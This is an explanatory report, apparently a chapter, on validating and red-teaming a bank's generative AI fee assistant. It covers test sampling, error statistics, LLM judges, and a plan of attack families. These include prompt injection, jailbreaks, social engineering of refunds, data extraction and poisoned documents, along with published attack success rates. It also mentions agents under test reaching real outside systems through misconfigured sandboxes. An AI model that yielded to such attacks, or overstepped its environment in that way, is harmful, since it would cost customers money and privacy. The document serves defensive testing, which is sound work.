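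Breeden is right that testing must continue after launch, but monitoring often detects harm only after it has reached a customer. The bank can correct a misquoted fee the next day, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's account history to a stranger. Breeden also warns that people who watch for rare failures become less alert and come to rely on automated answers, so he wants AI to help with the monitoring. For the fee assistant, the bank could shorten the checks on errors it can easily correct, start a read-only pilot early, and keep the full process for refunds and account access.

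### Whether gates reduce incidents

The works cited here support gates with reasoning rather than measured results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the stages in detail but do not compare incidents before and after a bank adopted them, and iason's summary gives no incident figures. A gate plausibly prevents some harm, because a team that must show its evidence to someone with the power to refuse has a reason to fix faults early. It is much less clear how much harm a gate prevents, or whether seven gates work better than three.

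Simply comparing incident counts between banks would be misleading. A bank with strict gates may keep better records, and so report 12 incidents while a careless competitor reports three. It may also have introduced the gates because its systems were riskier to begin with. Comparing one bank's counts over time has a similar problem, because the number of launches and the skill of attackers change from year to year.

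A bank can still learn from its own files by working out, after each incident, which gate should have caught the fault and whether the cause was a missing test, a test that failed to detect it, or a waiver. If eight of ten incidents involve systems running on waivers, stricter limits on waivers would probably do more good than another round of red-teaming.

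## The validation evidence for a generative system

A project can pass every gate without anyone learning how often the assistant is wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly notes that governance frameworks show that an institution has roles, policies and controls but do not assess any particular agent. At the end of validation, the invented bank needs evidence about the fee assistant itself.

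Validators must first decide what to test, since the vendor's language model is only one part of the assistant. The bank has added a prompt, a search tool that retrieves passages from its fee schedule, access to the payment software, and guardrails. *Move Fast Without Breaking the Bank*, a 2026 paper from the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI) and others, recommends governing the whole workflow as one object, according to iason's summary.

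### The three parts of validation, applied to the whole assistant

The table applies the three parts of validation, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues keep for generative AI, to each component of the fee assistant.

| Component | Conceptual soundness | Outcomes analysis | Ongoing monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | Why it suits fee questions; its known weaknesses | Accuracy with all other components in place | A new version from the vendor |
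| Prompt | Why each instruction is there | Replies to reworded questions | Any edit to the text |
| Retrieved documents | Who approves them and how the software divides them | Whether the search finds the right passage and the reply matches it | Expired fee schedules |
| Payment tool | Why the assistant needs to pay refunds | Right account, right amount, one payment | Unusual refund totals |
| Guardrails | What each one should block | Harmful replies stopped, honest questions let through | A rising share of blocked messages |

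Validators concentrate on the bank's own choices because the vendor's model is largely hidden from them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask developers to review research on the model's weaknesses, justify the prompt and the settings that control randomness, and check how much text the model can read at once. According to iason, many such choices are rules of thumb with little theory behind them, so developers have to justify them in writing. For example, a developer whose system retrieves five passages per question should be able to show how it performed with ten.

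Even a careful review leaves most of the model unexplained. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that validators may be able to trace the facts in one reply to a source, but that explaining the model's behaviour in general is much harder. Validators therefore rely more on outcomes analysis. Before launch, they also check that the monitoring plan names its measures, their thresholds and the action that follows a breach.

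### Drawing the test questions

To make the test resemble live use, the bank could take last year's fee questions from its call centre, remove personal details, group the questions by type of fee and sample from each group in proportion to its size.

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate test questions automatically. Software groups the bank's documents by topic and samples from each group, and a language model writes questions about the sampled documents. Because every topic is sampled, the questions cover obscure subjects such as safe deposit boxes. But the topics come from what the bank has written rather than what customers ask, so the method is better for finding gaps than for estimating an error rate, unless the bank weights the topics by how often customers ask about them.

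Questions written by a model can also be unrealistic. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the banking software firm Backbase, reports that questions a model wrote in a single step averaged about 20 words, compared with 10 for real customers' questions. A test made up of long, tidy questions would not show how the assistant handles short queries such as "wire fee canada".

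Developers need their own test set, but validators should not rely on it. Suppose the developers rewrite the prompt until the assistant passes 198 of their 200 questions. The 99% pass rate partly reflects how closely they fitted the prompt to those questions, and the assistant might pass only 95% of a new set. The questions also miss failures the developers did not think of. *Banking Done Right* (2025) reports a test of the Ryt AI banking assistant on 2,000 conversations, which a language model drafted and banking experts corrected. The set is large and includes conversations with up to ten earlier turns. However, the people who built the system also built the test, so a validator should treat the results as a claim to check.

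Once the validators report which test questions the assistant failed, the developers will fix those answers, and a retest with the same questions can no longer show whether the assistant has improved elsewhere. The bank should also keep a second set of questions hidden from the developers for the retest.

### Accuracy on fee questions

Validators measure accuracy by comparing each reply with a reference answer, which one person has written from the official fee schedule and a colleague has checked. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests checking that the reply includes the required values, covers the mandatory points and contains no contradictions. For a question about international transfers, a correct reply might have to give the $45 fee and warn that the receiving bank may also charge a fee.

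Suppose the validators ask 400 fee questions and find six wrong answers. The error rate is 1.5%, but another 400 questions would probably give a different figure. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 3.2%. If each of the 40,000 monthly conversations contained one fee question, the assistant would give about 600 wrong answers a month, with a plausible range of 280 to 1,300.

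If the bank had set a limit of 2% in advance, the assistant's measured rate would pass, although the true rate could be 3%. A stricter bank might require the top of the interval to be below 2%. With a measured rate of 1.5%, meeting that requirement would take about 3,000 questions, which is practical only if software marks most of the answers.

The average error rate can also hide where the errors are. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting results by category, along with the worst failures. Suppose all six errors came from 40 questions about foreign transactions. The error rate for that topic is 15%, with an interval of about 7% to 29%, and the other 360 questions produced no errors. The bank could send customers with foreign transactions to staff and release the system for the remaining topics. It should first test those topics on fresh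 questions, because choosing what to exclude after seeing the results biases the measured error rate for the rest downward.

Whether 1.5% is tolerable depends on what customers do with the wrong answers. A customer told that a $30 transfer costs $35 might look for a cheaper bank, while one told that it is free might make ten transfers and owe $300. Breeden gives no error rate for the human staff he would compare the system with, so the bank would have to measure its own staff's rate, perhaps by having the same reviewers mark recorded calls by the same standard.

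That comparison needs a large sample. If staff made 12 errors in 400 calls, twice as many as the assistant, two equally accurate groups would still show a gap that wide by chance about 15% of the time. The bank would need about 1,500 conversations of each kind to have a good chance of confirming a real difference of that size. Even at equal error rates, the assistant could do more harm, because it may repeat a mistake to everyone who asks, while a clerk's mistake affects only her own callers.

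An error rate of 1.5% seems too high for full release if the errors cost customers a lot of money and the bank can easily prevent them, for example by having software insert the amount from the fee table instead of letting the model write it. The same rate might be acceptable in a small pilot in which the bank honours any fee the assistant understates.

### Whether the answer rests on its source

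An assistant can be right by luck. It may give a typical transfer fee from its training data that happens to match the bank's fee until the bank changes it. Validators therefore check separately whether the search found the right passage and whether every claim in the reply comes from the retrieved passages.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three automated checks for invented facts in a system's reply. The first uses a model trained to recognise contradictions to compare each part of the reply with the source. The second generates several replies to the same question and treats disagreement between them as a warning. The third turns the key facts in the reply into questions, has a language model answer them independently, and looks for differences.

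Each of these checks can miss errors. If the source gives a monthly fee of $12 but never mentions students, a check for contradictions alone may pass a reply that says students pay nothing. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for evaluating language models, counts both unsupported and contradicted claims as failures. Comparing repeated replies cannot reveal a mistake that the assistant makes every time.

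A reply can also be faithful to a document the assistant should not have used. For regulated settings such as banking, AuditKIT includes checks on whether the documents were current on the relevant date and whether the user had the right to see them. If the bank raises a fee on 1 March but leaves the old schedule in the search index, the assistant may quote the old fee and cite that schedule correctly. Validators can test for this by putting an expired schedule in the index with the current one.

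### Stability when customers repeat or reword a question

Validators should ask each question several times in the same words and then in different words. Any fee stated in the replies should stay the same even if the wording changes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest adding synonyms and misspellings, and changing the order of the retrieved passages. Order matters because, according to research that Katerenchuk and colleagues cite, language models give more weight to the beginning and end of a long text than to the middle.

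With one run per question, the six wrong answers are hard to interpret. They could come from six questions that the assistant always gets wrong, or from 30 questions that it gets wrong one time in five. The first pattern suggests a few bad documents or instructions, while the second suggests a wider weakness. Five runs per question would help distinguish the two patterns.

If validators run the same 400 questions five times, they should not calculate the confidence interval as if they had asked 2,000 different questions. Answers to the same question tend to fail together, so that interval would be too narrow.

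### Differences between customer groups

Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend comparing results for protected groups with results for everyone else. A bank often does not know a customer's ethnicity or first language, but its validators can write two versions of each question, such as one in standard English and one with errors typical of people who learned English later. Because the content is the same in both versions, any difference in accuracy is unlikely to come from the difficulty of the question.

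Suppose the validators test 200 pairs. In nine, the assistant fails only the second-language version, and in one it fails only the standard version. If the style of English made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the bank should look for a cause. It should also compare refusals, because an assistant could be equally accurate for both groups but send one group to the call centre far more often.

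### Refusals and transfers to staff

The test set should include questions that the documents do not answer, to check whether the assistant declines them. Katerenchuk and colleagues included such questions in a test of 258 questions from three financial institutions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined 20.2% of the questions, Google's Gemma 3 declined 4.3%, and their own model, a version of Gemma trained on banking material, declined 12.0%.

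The refusal rate alone does not show whether a system refused the right questions. Katerenchuk and colleagues report that an experimental version of their model declined 13.2% of questions, and that 56% of those refusals were correct. Of the roughly 34 refusals, 15 were for questions the model could have answered. An unnecessary refusal does less harm than an invented fee, but it still sends the customer to the call centre.

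Validators also need to check what the assistant did, because its reply may be misleading. For example, it might tell a customer that it has transferred them to a colleague without starting the transfer. Payzun and colleagues distinguish tests that look only at the final reply from tests that inspect the full record of tool use, and consider the second kind more important as a system gains authority. For refunds, validators should confirm that the assistant credited the right account, and only once. They should also test what it does when the payment software does not respond, since retrying could pay the customer twice.

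### Using another language model as judge

People would take a long time to mark a test with thousands of replies, so validators often use a second language model as a judge. They give it the question, the source, the reply and a written standard, and it returns a verdict. Conventional software can check a dollar amount more reliably, so the judge is most useful for marking the explanation that accompanies the amount.

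Before relying on a judge, the bank should compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers who have not seen them. Simple agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 10 of 200 replies are wrong, a judge that passes everything will agree with the reviewers 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each side passes a reply. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

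A high kappa can be misleading if the sample contains a much higher share of errors than live use. Suppose the bank collects 100 wrong replies and 200 correct ones. The judge catches 90 of the wrong ones and fails four of the correct ones, for a kappa of 0.89. In the 400-question test, which has six wrong answers, this judge would catch about five of them but fail about eight correct answers. Its error count would be roughly double the true number. People should therefore read every reply that the judge fails and a sample of those it passes.

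Two studies outside banking made this comparison. *ProactBench* (2026) sampled 60 moments from conversations with five models and compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with the majority view of human raters. The researchers chose their main statistics in advance, which kept them from picking the most flattering one later. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an expert rescored 50 replies that a small judge model had scored for invented content, and 45 of the expert's scores were within 10 points of the judge's. But the judge had given 41 of the replies scores of 80 or more, so the sample provides little evidence of how it scores accurate replies.

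Judges also have known biases. Payzun and colleagues list preferences for the first of two answers, longer answers, and answers from the judge's own model family. To counter these, validators can present each pair in both orders, include conciseness in the marking standard, and use judges from different vendors. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) calls Gemini 2.5 Pro an independent judge, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, ran the evaluation workloads.

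A system can also learn the preferences of the model that scores it. Katerenchuk and colleagues used JudgeLM, a model built to grade answers, both to filter part of their training data and to score the finished system. Their system scored 6.21 out of 10, against 5.72 for GPT-4.1, but some of that lead may reflect JudgeLM's preferences rather than better answers.

Sudjianto and colleagues object to relying on language models as judges, because a judge may share the errors of the system it evaluates and banks cannot easily explain its decisions. They prefer numerical measures of similarity in meaning, adjusted to match human labels, with a statistical method that flags uncertain results. However, similarity measures can miss a wrong fee, because "the fee is $25" and "the fee is $35" are almost the same sentence.

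Breeden thinks most shared bias comes from asking the judge vague questions. He would have people list statements that must be true of a compliant message, then ask the judge to check each one instead of asking whether the message is ethical. This works well for errors people can anticipate, such as a missing warning about other banks' charges. It is less likely to catch an invented student exemption unless the list includes a general ban on unsupported claims.

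Banks seem reluctant to leave the decision to an AI judge. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a Risk.net study of 44 banks, found that few use one for sign-off without a person.

### Published validations in banks

*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, in the Journal of Risk Model Validation, includes a case study on sanctions screening. Banks compare the names of customers and payees with lists of sanctioned people, which produces many false alarms. The system in the study uses a language model to reduce alerts. The paper proposes measuring how much the output varies with the prompt, how stable it is and how well it agrees with human judgment. According to the abstract, the system improved precision and made decisions easier to audit, but the abstract gives no sample size or error rates.

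Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real matches, and a system can raise it while missing a real match. Suppose 20 of 10,000 alerts are real. If the system keeps 1,000 alerts, including 19 of the real ones, precision rises from 0.2% to 1.9%, but one sanctioned person gets through. A validator would need to know the number of missed matches before approving the system.

*Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) describes a broader test of more than a thousand outputs. Language models helped create the test data and grade the results, and subject experts reviewed them. The abstract covers accuracy, privacy, bias and robustness but reports no failure rates, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for the safety of the tools.

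Katerenchuk and colleagues compared two models in live use at a large US credit union. The older model handled 1,044 customer queries and the new one handled 2,253, using the same documents and search system. The share of queries resolved without a transfer to staff rose from 77.4% to 84.5%. Customer satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, a difference that could be chance. Resolution is a weak substitute for accuracy, since a customer who receives a confident but wrong answer may see no reason to ask for a person. The developers also evaluated their own product, so a bank that wants to buy it should repeat the test with its own questions.

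### When validators test the wrong system

A vendor's benchmark score describes how its model performed on someone else's questions. In tests by Katerenchuk and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 0.900 on questions from banks but 0.238 on FinanceBench, a public set of questions about company filings. The two scores may not measure exactly the same thing, but a gap that large shows how much a result depends on the test. Payzun and colleagues accept benchmarks for comparing and screening models, but not as grounds for approval. Their position paper reports no measurements of its own, but its argument is sound for an assistant whose answers come from one bank's fee schedule.

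Validators can make a similar mistake by testing the vendor's model without the bank's documents. The model may explain overdrafts correctly in that test, then quote last year's fee in live use because the search tool retrieved an old page. Pasting the correct page into every test question also leaves the search tool untested.

Running the model with the correct page still helps find the cause of an error. Payzun and colleagues recommend rerunning tasks with one component fixed or switched off. For the six wrong fee answers, the validators could supply the correct passage by hand and ask each question several times. If four of the answers become consistently correct, the search tool is the likely cause of those errors, and a better language model would probably do little to fix them.

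## Planning and running the red-team exercise

Red-teaming needs as much planning as validation does. If the bank asks six employees to break the fee assistant without further guidance, one may spend the week getting it to produce swear words, while another gets a refund but cannot reproduce the result. An approver could do little with either finding. The bank therefore writes a plan before testing starts, covering what must not happen, who might cause it, what access the testers get and which attacks they will try.

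### Forbidden outcomes in testable terms

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of public exercises and research, examines what counted as success in each exercise. "The assistant misbehaves" is a poor criterion because two testers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether it was met.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents at a fictional shop. Every attack aims at an action that the shop's written policy explicitly prohibits. In one scenario, a customer tries to have a refund sent to a new gift card at an outside email address without the required approval. Software checks which tools the agent used and compares the shop's database with the state it should be in, so an agent that writes a refusal but issues the card anyway fails. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also checks what agents do in a test database,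 across 31 financial scenarios that include loans, insurance claims and payments.

The invented bank forbids four outcomes:

| Forbidden outcome | What counts as a success for the attacker | How the bank decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned refund | The payment record shows a refund that the fee rules do not allow, or one above the limits | Software compares the record with the rules |
| Another customer's data | The reply or the tool record contains any detail from an account other than the one in the chat | Software searches for details planted in the other accounts |
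| False fee statement | The reply gives a fee, exemption or deadline that contradicts the current schedule | Software checks amounts; a person reads the rest |
| Unlawful advice | The reply recommends a particular investment, loan or tax step, or gives practical help with a financial crime | A compliance specialist reads the reply |

The advice rule is deliberately wider than the law so that testers can apply it. A tester can tell whether the assistant recommended a particular fund, but she can't settle in the middle of an exercise whether that counts as unlicensed advice, because the answer can depend on who says it, to whom and in which state.

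An assistant that refused every request would never produce these outcomes, so the plan also needs honest tasks. Hashemi Rad and colleagues pair each attack with at least one similar request that the policy allows. Their main score multiplies the credit for resisting an attack by the agent's success rate on the matching honest tasks. An agent that resists the gift-card trick but completes only half of the matching requests gets half the credit. For the fee assistant, one honest task might involve an angry, vague customer who really is owed $35.

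Filing findings under standard names lets an auditor or vendor compare them with other tests. The closest thing to an official American vocabulary is the generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote as a companion to a voluntary general framework. In its terms, an invented fee is a "confabulation", a leaked balance belongs under data privacy, and prompt injection belongs under information security. An unearned refund has no category of its own, so the bank could file it under information security when an attack caused it. For naming the attacks themselves, Mindgard, a vendor of AI security testing, points to NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

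### Who might cause them, and what testers may see

Different people could bring about the same outcome, and they start with different knowledge:

- A fraudster wants money, will try many times and may share a trick that works. He knows the refund rules as well as any customer can.
- A curious customer wants to see what happens. She may stumble on another person's data without intending any harm, then post a screenshot.
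- A careless employee has access that outsiders lack. For example, he might save a draft fee schedule in the folder that the assistant searches.
- A poisoned document contains text that someone wrote to steer the assistant. Its author may never open a chat, and the customer whose conversation triggers it may be innocent.

The bank then decides how much to tell the testers. Testers who get only the public chat window work under the same conditions as a stranger, but they may spend most of their time learning rules that a patient fraudster would already know. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour et al., 2025) measured how much knowing the rules helps an attacker. Its automated attacker reads a company's policy and plans its story around it. Against an airline agent running on GPT-4o, it got the agent to take a forbidden action in 70.0% of runs. A simulated customer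 who asked for the same thing without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%, and a widely known general jailbreak in 35.0%. The model is old and the test covered only 20 airline tasks, so the rates are a poor guide to the risk from a current assistant. The gap still suggests that a bank will underestimate its risk if its testers don't know the rules.

Hiding the policy gives limited protection. Hashemi Rad and colleagues kept it from their simulated customers, and newer models still failed often: Claude Opus 4.8 in 28% of attacks, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. These figures include conversations in which the agent resisted the attack but then failed to complete a legitimate request from the same customer, so they are not theft rates.

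For the fee assistant, all testers should receive the written refund rules. Two of them should also see the prompt, the tool descriptions and the tool records, so they can tell why an attack failed and whether a small change would make it work. The log should include what access each attack needed. A weakness that someone could find only by reading the prompt is less urgent than one that a customer could find quickly without it, although prompts do leak.

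### Building the attack families

Gehrmann and colleagues note that prompt injection and jailbreaking, which share one category in their list of content risks, describe a method rather than an outcome. The bank should keep the two apart in its plan, since the same method might win a refund in one conversation and reveal a balance in another. The main methods, defined by their effects, are these:

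| Attack type | Definition | Possible effect on the fee assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The customer's own message displaces the bank's instructions | It ignores the refund rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | Text in a document or record displaces the bank's instructions | It acts for a stranger during an honest customer's chat |
| Jailbreaking | The wording of a request leads the model to drop its restrictions | It gives advice the bank forbids |
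| Social engineering | A false story or pressure makes a forbidden request seem legitimate | It pays a refund nobody owes |
| Data extraction | A series of questions draws out confidential information | It reveals another customer's details piece by piece |
| Data poisoning | Someone corrupts the data from which a model learns | It carries a fault that the bank did not introduce |

*Generative AI in Financial Institution* (Saha, Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes poisoning as a supply-chain risk and gives the example of a fraud detector that has learned to ignore certain frauds. The bank can't test the vendor's training data in a red-team exercise, but it can test what happens when somebody tampers with a document in its own search index. This counts as indirect prompt injection if the text contains instructions for the model.

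An attack family combines one idea with one forbidden outcome. Twelve of the bank's 30 families target unearned refunds, eight target other customers' data, six target false fee statements and four target unlawful advice. Each family gets 20 attempts, for a total of 600. Refunds get the largest share because they offer an attacker the clearest reward.

The number of families matters because testers can easily produce many attempts from very few ideas. *TACT-Bench* contains 2,852 tasks, but its researchers wrote only 40 by hand, from 17 scenarios, and used software to vary names, orders, tone and length or to join tasks together. That variety helps testers find out whether a weakness depends on the wording, but it would not reveal a kind of weakness that the 17 scenarios don't cover.

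Systems can also rank differently depending on whether results are counted by attempt or by weakness. Yang and colleagues tried eight attack techniques on each of 107 weaknesses, for 856 attacks. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Haiku 4.5 (6.7%) than against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (7.4%), but at least one technique worked on 26.2% of the weaknesses with Haiku and only 20.6% with Sonnet. The bank could not calculate the rates by weakness if its log did not record the family.

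Some test families should begin with a legitimate request. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had simulated customers complete a legitimate task and then attempt an unrelated attack in the same conversation. The average failure rate across six models was 56%, compared with 39% when the attack came alone. Conversation length does not seem to explain the whole difference, because attacks spread over a similar number of messages succeeded less often against the two models the researchers compared. A test in which every conversation starts with the attack would miss this effect.

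The 20 attempts in a family differ in wording, length, customer and amount, and they should also cover the languages customers use. *FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with financial crime in English and Chinese. Under one automated attack, a small Llama 3 model complied fully with 35% of the English requests and 79% of the Chinese ones. InternLM3 was somewhat weaker in English under the same attack, so a bank can't guess which language a model will be weaker in.

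### What finance benchmarks can supply

Testers can draw ideas for the four advice families from published benchmarks. Hou and colleagues collected 1,881 cases, mostly from court judgments and ethics exam material, and sorted them into 11 types of financial crime and three types of ethical violation. Many of the cases are based on what real offenders did, so they contain details that a tester might not invent.

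The researchers kept only requests that the model Qwen2.5-32B clearly refused when asked plainly, then attacked it and five other models. Three automated attacks obtained complete answers from Qwen2.5-32B for an average of 88% of the English financial-crime requests. So a model's refusal of a plain request is poor evidence that it will refuse a disguised one.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) presents 989 prompts, written with financial experts and a language model, that cover seven areas, including market abuse, fraud and discriminatory lending. At the lowest randomness setting, nine open models gave harmful answers to between 53% and 92% of single prompts. Those rates probably overstate the danger for a bank, because the test's system prompt encouraged the model to explain financial crime in technical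 detail, while the fee assistant's prompt would discourage this.

Neither benchmark can replace the bank's own families. The models in both had no access to accounts or payment software, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, was far weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. The agents in *FinVault* and *TACT-Bench* are more like the fee assistant because they can change records. But a good score on a fictional shop's refund policy does not show that the assistant will follow the bank's.

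### People, software and specialists

Human testers are good at noticing odd behaviour and following it up. If the assistant mentions a "goodwill code" that nobody asked about, a person will probably ask what it is. But at ten minutes per attempt, 600 attempts would take 100 hours. People also avoid unpleasant subjects. In the Bloomberg exercises that Gehrmann and colleagues analysed, only 10 of 5,898 unsafe inputs involved discrimination, partly because the organisers had not targeted it and partly because participants were reluctant to try.

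Software can run hundreds of attack conversations overnight and keep trying after each refusal. Dimino and colleagues let an attacking model revise its request for up to five rounds, using comments from the models that judged each reply. One small open model, Nemotron-3-Nano, gave harmful answers to 53% of prompts after one round and 96% after five. Some of the increase was inevitable, since each round retried only the prompts that had not yet worked. But fraudsters also keep trying, so a bank that allows only one message per attack will underestimate how often its model can be made to give harmful answers.

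Automated attackers can refuse to attack. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used a model to play a dishonest customer and discarded the conversations in which it refused the role. A bank that counted such conversations as attacks its assistant had resisted would make the assistant look safer than it is.

Domain specialists know where the rules leave room for judgment. An employee who handles fee disputes knows which excuses staff usually accept, and a fraud investigator knows which ones are usually false. Yang and colleagues suggest that this discretion explains why insurance tasks were so vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 65% of the time against Qwen3-Max. Their results only partly support that theory, because insurance was the most vulnerable of six business areas for only three of the ten models. Specialists are expensive, however, and may know nothing about language models.

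*FinVault* combines all three. Compliance professionals and security researchers designed the first attacks, language models produced variations, and security experts checked that each variation was realistic and had a clear test of success. The bank could do the same on a smaller scale. Two specialists and two experienced testers would spend three days exploring the assistant and drafting families. Software would then expand each family to 20 attempts, and a person would remove any that made no sense. The team would finalize the list before the formal run. Any new idea during the run would become an extra family with its own 20 attempts, rather than replacing one that was going badly.

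To make results repeatable, the team restores every account to the same starting state before each attempt and uses one frozen version of the assistant. In a strict version of this approach, *FinHarness* (2026) reruns 107 attack cases and 107 honest cases from *FinVault* with the same model and instructions, sets the model's randomness to zero, runs each case once, and changes only the safety controls. Any difference in the results should then come mostly from the controls.

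Those settings suit a comparison of guardrails, but customers will use the fee assistant with its normal randomness on. The bank should therefore test at the live settings and rerun any attack that works. Nakash and colleagues ran every task four times for this reason. Their attacker's success rate against the GPT-4o airline agent was 70.0% with one try and 83.8% with three. The bank logs its reruns separately so that they do not add to the 600.

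An attack that adapts to the assistant's replies can't be replayed exactly, because a different reply calls for a different next message. The team can save the customer's messages from each successful conversation and resend them unchanged, then have the attacking software try to reach the same goal from scratch. If only the new attempt works, the weakness remains but the saved wording no longer triggers it.

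### How much the guardrails missed at Bloomberg

Gehrmann and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a bank shouldn't rely on a guardrail's good published score to save effort. Some of their 14 categories of content risk are familiar from general AI safety work, such as offensive language and personal information. Others are specific to finance, including confidential disclosure, market misconduct and a lack of impartiality, which covers telling a user what to buy. Two open categories allow for risks particular to a country or product.

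The data came from four red-team events on systems that answer financial questions. The participants had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and all received training on the categories. The events produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. At least three annotators labelled most items, with the majority deciding. The annotators judged 57% of the inputs unsafe but only 11% of the outputs, since an unsafe question often receives a harmless answer.

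The researchers ran four open guardrails on the Bloomberg material: Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, AEGIS and ShieldGemma. In their default form, the guardrails caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs and at most 12% of the unsafe outputs. Llama Guard 3 did badly even on violence, weapons and similar subjects, which it was meant to cover. Its makers reported a score of 0.94 on their own test, where 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.34 on the Bloomberg material.

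Adding the financial categories to the guardrails' instructions substantially improved only ShieldGemma. Its catch rate on inputs rose from 10% to 35%, but it then blocked 33% of 649 ordinary business questions. With a similar filter and one question per conversation, the fee assistant would wrongly block about 13,000 customers a month.

These filters are older, and the researchers did not test a separate one that Meta had released for prompt injection. Newer filters still trade off catching attacks against flagging honest requests. Yang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 detected 61% of attacks on financial agents but flagged 30% of honest requests, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 12% of honest requests but detected only 22% of attacks. The red team should attack the assistant with its guardrails switched on, and the honest tasks should pass through the same filters.

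### Severity and the log

Counting successful attacks gives a rude reply the same weight as a leaked account. Dimino and colleagues try to correct this by having three language models rate the severity of each harmful answer as low, medium or high, with weights of one third, two thirds and one. A legal or ethical disclaimer reduces the penalty by up to a fifth. This small reduction seems about right, since a warning does little to make a fraud plan less usable.

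Their overall score is less suitable for a release decision, because it adds credit for good behaviour. Under the default settings, a severe answer that all three judges call harmful scores −0.5 if it has no disclaimer. A refusal that offers safe guidance scores +0.5 when all three agree. One of each averages to zero. A bank would not want 100 helpful refusals to cancel out 100 leaked accounts, so it should report each severity level separately:

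| Severity | Meaning for the fee assistant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The red team can stop the launch | Any detail from another customer's account; refunds above the daily limit |
| High | Direct loss or practical help with a crime, within the limits | An unearned $50 refund |
| Medium | A customer could lose money or act on bad advice | A transfer fee of $45 described as free |
| Low | Embarrassing or off-topic, with no likely loss | A joke about a competitor |

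Testers rate each finding's severity by its consequence and record separately how easily the attack works. Otherwise, a tester who reached another customer's balance after 19 failed attempts might rate the leak as medium because it was difficult, and an approver would never learn that it was a leak.

Each attempt gets an entry in the log, including the ones that fail. Without the failures, nobody could work out how often an attack succeeds or check that the team tried everything in the plan. An entry could look like this:

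| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempt and family | Attempt 7 of 20, family 4: false claim that staff approved a refund |
| Intended outcome | Unearned refund |
| Attacker and access | Fraudster; chat window and written refund rules |
| Tester | Attack software, with its version; a named employee reviewed the result |
| System | Versions of the language model, prompt, guardrails, documents and payment rules |
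| Starting state | Dummy customer 112; one fee charged correctly; no refund owed |
| Record | Full conversation, every tool call, and account records before and after |
| Result | $35 refund paid; severity high |
| Reruns | Worked in 3 of 5 |
| Follow-up | Owner of the fix, new version, result of the retest |

The finished log shows how to defraud the bank, so only the people who run, fix or approve the assistant should be able to open it. The approval file should describe successful attacks without reproducing them.

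### Keeping the test away from real systems

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems because the test environments were misconfigured. An agent told to get past a barrier may treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise. The fee assistant has far fewer tools than those models, but a careless test could still pay out real money, send messages to real customers or leave a poisoned document in the index that the live assistant searches.

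The main protection is isolation, so the test environment should block every outgoing connection except those it needs. If the language model runs on the vendor's computers, the bank allows a connection to that service and, if necessary, to the model that generates the attacks. Before the first attack, an engineer tries to reach a public website and the live payment system from inside the environment and confirms that both connections fail. She repeats the check whenever someone changes the configuration, because the settings may be wrong even if the written design is sound.

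The accounts and money should be fictitious. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used invented customers, fictional records and a database cut off from real systems. The bank can also give each dummy customer a distinctive detail, such as a surname that appears nowhere else, so that leaks are easy to spot. The passwords and access keys in the test should not work anywhere else, because a live key could expose real customers even if the test accounts are fictitious.

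The bank also needs a stop switch that the agent can't reach. It should cut the network connection and cancel the access keys, since a message asking the agent to stop may not work. A named person watches the run and can use the switch without asking permission. The switch also operates automatically if the agent tries to contact an address that is not on the list. The team should rehearse using it before the formal run and measure how long the last action takes to stop. Overnight runs also need somebody on duty.

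When the run ends, the team cancels the keys, deletes the planted documents and checks the network records for any contact it missed. A well-isolated copy may still differ from the live system, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge about their own test environments. After the bank installs the assistant for live use, but before any customer has access, testers can repeat a few harmless attempts there with dummy accounts and a $1 refund limit.

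### Fixing, retesting and keeping the attacks

Suppose the assistant pays a $35 refund because a tester falsely claimed that an employee had approved it. A developer could add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to accept such claims, or make the payment software reject the refund unless there is a recorded approval. The prompt change may stop that false claim but fail against a different one, while the software check, like an enforced refund limit, works regardless of what the model writes.

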